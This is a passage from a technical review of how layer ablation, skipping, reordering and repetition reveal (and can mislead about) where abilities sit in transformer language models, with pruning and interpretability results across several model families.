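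Usama and Jung (2026), in *Beyond Adjacent Layers*, measured similarity in 13 models with centred kernel alignment. They counted pairs of layers with a similarity of at least 0.8 and found 3.6 to 15.9 times as many such pairs among non-adjacent layers as among adjacent ones. These ratios sound more striking than they are, because a 36-layer model has 595 non-adjacent pairs and only 35 adjacent ones. The share of possible pairs is more informative:

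| Model | Similar adjacent pairs | Similar non-adjacent pairs |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 35 of 35 (100%) | 555 of 595 (93%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31 of 31 (100%) | 376 of 465 (81%) |
| Mistral-7B | 30 of 31 (97%) | 182 of 465 (39%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 32 of 35 (91%) | 128 of 595 (22%) |
| Qwen3-14B | 37 of 39 (95%) | 158 of 741 (21%) |

Adjacent layers are still the most likely to be similar, but by this measure similarity extends much further across the stack in Llama than in Qwen3, the reverse of what Yun and colleagues found. The measures treat a large constant shared by every vector differently. It makes cosine similarity high throughout the stack, whereas centred kernel alignment removes it by subtracting the average first. Usama and Jung also averaged the vectors within each passage, while Yun and colleagues compared them token by token. Whether a model family's redundancy counts as local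 or distributed therefore depends on the measure.

In addition, similar streams do not show that two layers do the same job, because the stream carries earlier results forward.

The layer groups were still useful for pruning. Usama and Jung kept one layer from each group, halving the number of layers, and fine-tuned the result. Perplexity was lower than with Block Influence pruning in 12 of the 13 models, although two of those differences were too small to count as wins. In Mistral-7B, it was 13.4% higher. In Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity depended heavily on which layer they kept from each group. It was 35 when they kept the layer with the highest Block Influence and 450 when they kept the one most similar to the rest of the group.

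### Moving the MLPs before training

An ablation shows which parts a trained model depends on, but a model trained without those parts might learn to perform their functions in other parts. Ikeda, Yano and colleagues (2025), in *Layerwise Importance Analysis of Feed-Forward Networks in Transformer-based Language Models*, trained models from scratch with wider MLPs in the first, middle or final layers and no MLPs in the rest, keeping the total number of parameters the same.

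Concentrating the MLPs in 10–30% of the layers usually made the model worse. Placing them in the middle 70% gave the most consistent improvement. In a 40-layer model with 1.2 billion parameters, that meant removing the MLPs from the first six and last six layers. Compared with the standard design, perplexity on Wikipedia text fell by 1.1%, and accuracy on zsRE, a set of factual questions, rose by a relative 3.1%. Placing the MLPs in the final 70% instead raised perplexity by 1.7%.

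Moving MLP capacity to the middle helped both perplexity and factual recall. A model trained without MLPs at the ends can apparently learn to do without them. Ablations of finished models might still suggest a trade-off, because the MLP accounts for almost all of the last layer's importance for perplexity in Llama-2-7B. The differences are small (a 1.1% change in perplexity is only 0.011 nats), and the middle 70% of layers also includes much of the early and late thirds.

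The best position for the MLPs also varied with depth. A 12-layer model had its highest average score with the MLPs in the final 90% of layers. A 40-layer model with 570 million parameters did best with them in the first 90%, slightly better than with them in the middle 70%.

Ikeda and colleagues also calculated an importance score for each layer, and the middle layers scored highest. This is partly a result of their design, because the middle layers lose their MLPs only in arrangements that concentrate the MLPs at one end, in half of the stack or less, and most of these arrangements perform badly anyway.

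### What post-training leaves in place

After pretraining, developers usually train a model further to follow instructions or solve problems. In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, the layers critical for mathematics stayed the same despite this training in nearly every version of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The pattern of layer importance for TriviaQA was also stable across versions.

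The title claims more than the evidence supports. The researchers tested finished base models, so they showed that the pattern exists by the end of pretraining, but not when or why it forms. Their comparison of how each layer groups tokens gives a tentative clue, based on only one long prompt per task. On mathematics, the groupings differed most from the first layer's around layers 20–25 in Qwen and 13–18 in Llama, ranges that include the critical layers. On TriviaQA, the groupings changed little.

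*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* supports the idea that further training has little effect on how much of its depth a model uses. Models trained to write long chains of reasoning reasoned better than their ordinary counterparts but did not use more of their layers. The models also did not use more layers on harder problems.

A stable ablation map does not rule out other changes inside the model, since instruction tuning shifted the causal tracing peak in *Moir*. That experiment traced individual facts in a different model, so it does not contradict the stable ablation maps, but it limits how far their stability generalises.

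## What layer maps can and cannot show about how a model is organised

When a model fails at arithmetic without one particular layer, it is tempting to conclude that arithmetic happens in that layer. The ablation alone does not support this. If A is the ability and i is the layer, the full argument needs six premises:

1. Removing layer i lowers the score on a test of A.
2. The score falls because the model has lost A, rather than the ability to give a usable answer.
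3. Tests of other abilities do not suffer in the same way.
4. The damage comes from losing what layer i computes, rather than from giving later layers unfamiliar input.
5. Layer i carries out A itself, rather than passing on something that A needs.
6. No other layers do the same work.

It follows that A is located in layer i only if all the premises hold. A single-layer map supplies the first premise, and maps for several tests can supply the third. The other premises need different experiments.

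### Scores that fall for another reason

*Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of the second premise failing. The researchers skipped blocks of four layers in Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers numbered from 0, and tested the model on 2,800 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question.

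| Layers skipped | Accuracy | Most frequent answer | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.9% | A (31%) | |
| 20–23 | 13.1% | C (76%) | 124 |
| 24–27 | 17.5% | F (59%) | 203 |
| 28–31 | 27.2% | A (74%) | 117 |
| 32–35 | 43.5% | A (31%) | 175 |

Without layers 20 to 23, the model answered C to three-quarters of the questions, and it usually kept the same letter when the researchers shuffled the options. Its answers hardly depended on the questions, so the score cannot show whether it still had the facts. An ordinary map would still make these layers look like a store of knowledge.

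In the last row, skipping layers 32 to 35 barely changed the total, but it corrected 175 answers, so it must also have turned about 186 right answers wrong. If we locate an ability in the layers that damage it when skipped, we should also conclude that the last four layers contain the errors on those 175 questions. More likely, the model scored its top options almost equally on many of the questions. Shuffling the options turned about 12% of the intact model's answers from right to wrong and about as many from wrong to right.

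Limits on answer length can distort scores too. In *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (Labiosa, Buff and colleagues, 2026), one adjustment to the model Phi-3.5 seemed to raise accuracy on maths problems by 7.3 points when the researchers cut off answers at 100 tokens. With a limit of 512 tokens, the same adjustment lowered accuracy by 3.5 points. The short limit favoured models that wrote shorter answers.

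### Layers that pass information on

An ability can also depend on a layer that just passes on information from earlier layers. If attention in layer 20 only copies a recalled fact to the end of the prompt, removing that layer makes the fact unavailable, even though the model still stores it.

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured how much later layers rely on earlier ones. They worked mainly with the 80-layer Llama-3.1-70B and used ten GSM8K problems for most experiments. After skipping one layer, they compared what each later layer l added to the stream with what it normally adds:

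change = |f_l − f_l′| / |f_l|.

f_l is layer l's normal output and f_l′ is its output after the skip. They recorded the largest change over all tokens and prompts, so that even a rarely used connection would count. In a second version, they applied the skip only to tokens up to a certain point and measured the change only at later tokens.

Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed later layers' outputs considerably. Skipping one in the second half changed them much less, and had almost no effect at later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top. Yet the second-half layers were about as important as the others for predicting the current token. Most of them therefore seem to improve the next-token prediction directly, and largely independently of one another, rather than pass on results that later tokens need.

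A high removal score for a first-half layer is more ambiguous, because the layer could be producing information or relaying it from earlier layers. To find direct connections, Csordás and colleagues subtracted one layer's output from another layer's input without letting the change spread to other layers. Only a few pairs of layers had strong connections that affected later tokens, and in some of those pairs the layers were far apart.

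### Skipping, shuffling and swapping

Skipping a layer removes its computation and gives the next layer unfamiliar input. Reordering layers helps separate these effects, because it keeps every layer in the model but gives most of the reordered ones unfamiliar input. If unfamiliar input caused most of the damage, reordering a group of layers should be at least as harmful as skipping it.

In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) tried this mainly on Llama-2-7B, with no repair. They ran the first and last layers normally and changed a group of middle layers in six ways. They compared the changes by median score on five tests, rescaled so that guessing scored 0 and the intact model scored 1. The table orders the changes from least to most harmful.

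| Rank | Change to the middle layers |
|---|---|
| 1 | Give all of them the same input, average their outputs, and do this three times in a row |
| 2 | Run them in random order |
| 3 | Run them in reverse order |
| 4 | Give all of them the same input and average their outputs once |
| 5 | Skip them |
| 6 | Replace each one with a copy of the centre layer |

Running the layers in reverse order did less harm than leaving them out. So, at least in the middle of this stack, the layers' computations improve the model's output more than the unfamiliar input degrades it.

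The middle layers do not all do the same thing, or replacing them with copies of the centre layer would have been harmless. Instead, it did more damage than skipping them. Skipping removes even more of the original computations, so the extra damage must come from what the copies add. A layer that runs ten times may push the residual stream much too far in one direction.

Sun, Pickett and colleagues suggest that repeating the averaged group helps because some layers contribute only after others have prepared their input. A simpler explanation is that averaging shrinks each layer's contribution. With ten layers in parallel, the residual stream receives a tenth of each layer's output, and further passes restore some of the lost magnitude. This would also explain why the best number of passes grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers in the group.

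Lad and colleagues swapped neighbouring layers in GPT-2 and Pythia models and compared each swap with a deletion, using a million tokens of text. Swapping middle layers changed the predictions less than deleting them did. Deleting the first layer or swapping it with the second made the predictions extremely uncertain, with probability spread over many tokens. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in Pythia but left most of GPT-2's predictions intact.

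The order of layers matters most at the start and end of the stack. A high score for the first layer is weak evidence that any particular ability is located there, since all later layers need its output. Lad and colleagues regard the first layer as an extension of the embedding rather than a normal layer.

### Compensation by later layers

Low scores can also mislead, because later layers may make up for a missing one. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this in a 32-layer language model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. At the last token, they replaced the output of one attention sublayer with its output for a different prompt.

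They compared the sublayer's direct effect on the answer's logit, with every other layer held fixed, with its total effect, which is how far the logit actually falls when later layers can respond. One would expect the total effect to be larger, since removing a part can also disrupt whatever depends on it. For most prompts and layers, it was smaller:

total effect = direct effect − compensation.

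Later layers compensated most for ablations in the middle layers, restoring about 70% of the lost logit. If an attention sublayer there adds 5 to the answer's logit, removing it lowers the logit by only about 1.5, which is the effect an ablation map records.

The compensation had two sources. In some cases, a later attention sublayer added more than usual to the answer's logit, as layer 20 did after the researchers ablated attention in layer 18. Late MLPs that normally lower the logit of the most probable token also lowered it less. This second response does not require a backup copy of the fact, because these MLPs have a smaller logit to lower.

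*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports that models also compensate, though imperfectly, for the removal of a single attention head. This happened even with some heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B. No attention or MLP sublayer comes after those heads, so the final normalisation is presumably responsible.

Lad and colleagues suspect that GPT-2 tolerates deletions better than Pythia partly because it was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network. But McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a model trained without dropout.

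A small effect from removing a layer therefore does not show that the intact model makes little use of it, since the remaining layers can compensate. This matters a great deal for locating a computation but hardly matters for pruning, because the compensation also happens in the pruned model.

### Abilities spread over many layers

Some abilities may have no single location. Suppose ten layers each add 0.5 to the logit of the right answer, which ends up 2 points ahead of the best wrong one. Removing any one of these layers leaves the right answer 1.5 ahead, so a map of accuracy shows all ten as unimportant. On a harder question, each layer might still add 0.5 but the right answer might end up only 0.3 ahead. Removing any one layer would then make the answer wrong, so the map would show all ten as essential.

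Comparisons of deep and shallow models suggest that this spreading happens. Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the residual stream in Qwen2.5-14B, which has 48 layers, from the stream in Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 28. Each layer of the larger model generally matched the layer at the same relative depth in the smaller one. They conclude that the larger model mostly spreads the same computation over more layers. If so, the large model uses nearly two layers to do the work of one in the small model, and removing one layer from it should do less harm. Lad and colleagues did find deeper models more robust.

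The matching layers are only indirect evidence that the computations match. Both streams start close to the input tokens and end close to a prediction, which could produce some of the pattern even if the steps in between differed.

A nearly flat layer map partly reflects the network's design. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* compares language models with image-recognition networks. Like language models, image-recognition networks whose layers add their output to their input survive the removal of most individual layers, except the first, but those without this addition do not.

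### What a double dissociation adds

If removing a layer hurts a model's performance on test A but not on test B, A may be easier to disrupt. Suppose each removal does some general damage, and the model fails A when the damage exceeds 10 units but fails B only when it exceeds 30. A removal that does 20 units of damage makes the model fail A but not B, even though the model has lost nothing specific to A.

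A double dissociation requires one layer removal that harms test A and spares test B, and a second that harms B and spares A. If both tests reflected the same overall damage to the model, and A were simply more sensitive to it, no removal could harm B without also harming A. A double dissociation therefore shows that the two tests depend on the layers in different proportions. The term comes from neuropsychology, where researchers compare patients with different brain injuries.

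The proportions can differ even if no layer is specialised. Suppose the right answers to A and B each lead by 2 logits. Layer X adds 3 to the lead on A and 1 to the lead on B, and layer Y does the reverse. Without X the model gets A wrong and B right, and without Y it gets A right and B wrong. This is a perfect double dissociation, yet both layers contribute to both answers. The pattern also doesn't show what X and Y do. Either could store facts, pass them on, or match answers to option letters.

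The reordering experiments provide only a single dissociation. When Sun, Pickett and colleagues reversed the middle layers or ran them in parallel, scores fell more on GSM8K than on HellaSwag or WinoGrande. They infer that reasoning depends more on layer order. But they found no change that sharply lowered HellaSwag scores while preserving GSM8K scores, so arithmetic may just be easier to disrupt.

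Stronger evidence comes from Llama-3.1-8B, where two removals ranked in opposite order on MMLU and perplexity, which a single scale of damage cannot explain. This is not a textbook double dissociation, because both removals raised perplexity. MMLU and ARC-Easy, two science-related tests, also gave opposite results in Qwen3-14B, so such a pattern does not necessarily reflect a division between knowledge and prediction.

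### Running layers twice

Repeating a block of layers leaves every original computation in place, so any change in the score comes from the extra pass. Westerhoff and colleagues tried this with every contiguous block in Qwen3-8B, using questions from six subject areas of MMLU-Pro. Some repeats raised accuracy without any training, and repeating layers 18 to 22 raised it the most.

That gain is weak evidence for where an ability is located. A 36-layer model has 666 contiguous blocks of layers, and the best of so many probably owes some of its gain to luck. The experiment covers one model and one exam, and the researchers call the result correlational. Layers 20 to 22 are also part of the block whose removal made the model answer C to most questions. Running them a second time might therefore improve how the model chooses a letter rather than its knowledge.

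A related experiment shows that such gains can easily depend on the answer letters. For each question that Qwen3-8B got wrong, Westerhoff and colleagues searched for a combination of skipped and repeated layers that would correct the answer, and they found one for 6,866 questions. These combinations scored 94.2% on a fresh run, but only 17.7% after the researchers shuffled the answer options. The same shuffling barely changed the intact model's accuracy on the whole exam, which went from 42.2% to 41.9%.

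This does not show that the gain from layers 18 to 22 would vanish too. The search chose a separate combination for each question, and with many attempts and at most ten possible letters, it would often find the right letter by chance. Repeating the same layers for every question leaves far less room for such chance matches.

Skipping and repeating blocks of layers also revealed two apparent boundaries. Skipping or repeating blocks that spanned layer 6 ruined accuracy. The researchers also report that skipping a block beyond layer 25 made little difference. This second boundary is doubtful, because skipping layers 28 to 31 in their larger test lowered accuracy by almost 17 points.

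### Sensitivity, causality and repair

Even for a single kind of failure, different measures can point to different layers. Labiosa and colleagues studied what happens when typos and similar errors in a question make a model answer incorrectly. They made three maps of each model:

- Sensitivity is how far the errors turn the residual stream at each layer, measured as one minus the cosine between the average vectors for the clean and the corrupted question.
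- Causality is the share of failures that disappear when the researchers insert the clean vectors at that layer.
- Repair is the change in accuracy on corrupted questions after they train a small adapter, a set of extra weights, in five layers around that point.

Layers that ranked high on sensitivity tended to rank low on causality in Phi-3.5 and Llama-3-8B, with rank correlations between −0.72 and −0.88. If all three measures showed where the failure occurs, they should peak in the same layers.

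Only these two of the five main models passed a basic check, which required that inserting clean vectors at every layer fix at least 80% of failures. Gemma-2-9B failed the check and had a positive correlation of 0.39. Neighbouring layers give similar values, so each correlation is based on the equivalent of only three to five independent layers. Any two smooth curves that run in opposite directions across the layers would have a strongly negative correlation.

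The negative correlation across layers between the disturbance from typos and the benefit of clean vectors has a simple explanation in Llama-3-8B. The disturbance grows with depth, while an early correction leaves fewer layers for the error to spread through. Phi-3.5 is harder to explain, because both the disturbance and the benefit were greatest in early layers. The correlation could still be negative if the disturbance drops sharply after the first layer and then slowly grows again.

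Repair differed from both. The table shows how adapters in different layers changed accuracy on corrupted GSM8K problems, in percentage points. The exact layers vary slightly between models.

| Model | Layers 0–4 | Layers 5–9 | Early middle | Middle | Late middle | Last layers | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | −1.4 | −0.9 | −5.3 | −3.5 | −0.1 | +0.2 | −8.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.6 | −4.0 | −7.8 | −3.4 | −0.3 | +0.3 | −13.6 |
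| Llama-3-8B | −2.5 | −6.4 | not trained | −2.7 | +0.4 | +1.1 | −9.9 |

Most adapters made the models worse at the task they were meant to improve. Labiosa and colleagues think that early adapters disrupt all the layers after them, even when the question contains no errors. In support of this, they found that earlier adapters changed more of the later computation on clean questions. Inserting clean vectors supplies the exact correction for each question, whereas an adapter has to learn a single correction that works for all of them.

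They also claim that the layers their diagnostic maps highlight are the worst places for an adapter. This fits Llama-3-8B better than Phi-3.5. In Phi-3.5, restoring clean vectors helped most in layers 1 to 8, but adapters around those layers did much less harm than adapters in higher layers. On MMLU, where the model writes almost nothing, adapters had little effect in any layer. The results do support the narrower conclusion that the layer where restoring a vector fixes an answer need not be a good place to change the weights, which agrees with the research on editing facts.

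### Three pictures of the stack

Researchers interpret these maps in three main ways, which lead to different expectations. The first is that the model works in ordered stages. The second is that every layer makes a small improvement to the same developing prediction. The third, which Kim and colleagues defend for pruning, is that a layer is important only relative to a particular test.

| Experiment | Ordered stages | Gradual refinement | Importance relative to a test |
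|---|---|---|---|
| Swap neighbouring layers | Most damage where one stage meets the next | Little damage anywhere | Damage depends on the test |
| Read a prediction after each layer | Slow progress, then fast | Steady progress | No particular pattern |
| Change the test | Boundaries stay in place | Similar shape, different amounts of damage | Layers change rank |
| Compare shallow and deep models | Same stages in the same order | Same steps, but smaller | No particular pattern |

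Lad and colleagues base their four stages on several measurements besides deletion. Attention in the early layers concentrates on the previous five tokens, which is consistent with those layers assembling words and phrases. Neurons that raise the probability of particular tokens appear around the middle of the stack and are most common about 85% of the way through. In the last few layers, they are outnumbered by neurons that lower the probability of particular tokens. Lad and colleagues caution that the boundaries are fuzzy, that stages can overlap, and that individual tokens may follow different paths.

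Csordás and colleagues also found an abrupt change in Llama-3.1-70B. In much of the first half of the model, a layer's output points partly against the existing stream, which suggests the layer erases information. Around the middle, the outputs begin to point in the same direction as the stream and become smaller relative to it. Predictions read through the logit lens start to approach the final prediction at about the same depth.

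The abrupt change supports the view that the model works in distinct stages, but the layers in the second half make small, largely independent adjustments to one prediction, which looks like gradual refinement. Each view could describe a different part of the model. The logit lens may also make the change look more abrupt than it is, because it underestimates progress in early layers.

Harder problems did not shift the work to later layers, as one might expect if each step of a solution needed the results of the previous one. Csordás and colleagues calculated the average depth of the layers that influence later tokens, weighting each layer by its influence:

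depth score = sum over layers of (layer number × influence) / sum of influences.

The score did not rise with the difficulty of maths problems or with the number of facts the model had to combine to answer a question. Each level had only 20 examples, so the test could have missed a small increase. Small models trained from scratch on mathematics did use more depth for later steps, so the failure to use more depth on harder problems is not a fixed property of transformers.

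The stages and refinement pictures don't explain why scores on MMLU and WinoGrande fall together while ARC-Easy behaves differently. The third picture, in which a layer's importance depends on the test, allows for this, but it predicts very little in advance because it fits almost any difference between two maps. Its strongest form is also wrong, because removing the first layer ruins scores on nearly every test in most models. Some properties of layers hardly depend on the test. Labiosa and colleagues compared sensitivity maps for GSM8K, MMLU and a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and found correlations above 0.95 in both models they checked. The third picture is most convincing for the middle layers, whose removal scores are small enough that a different set of questions can change their order.
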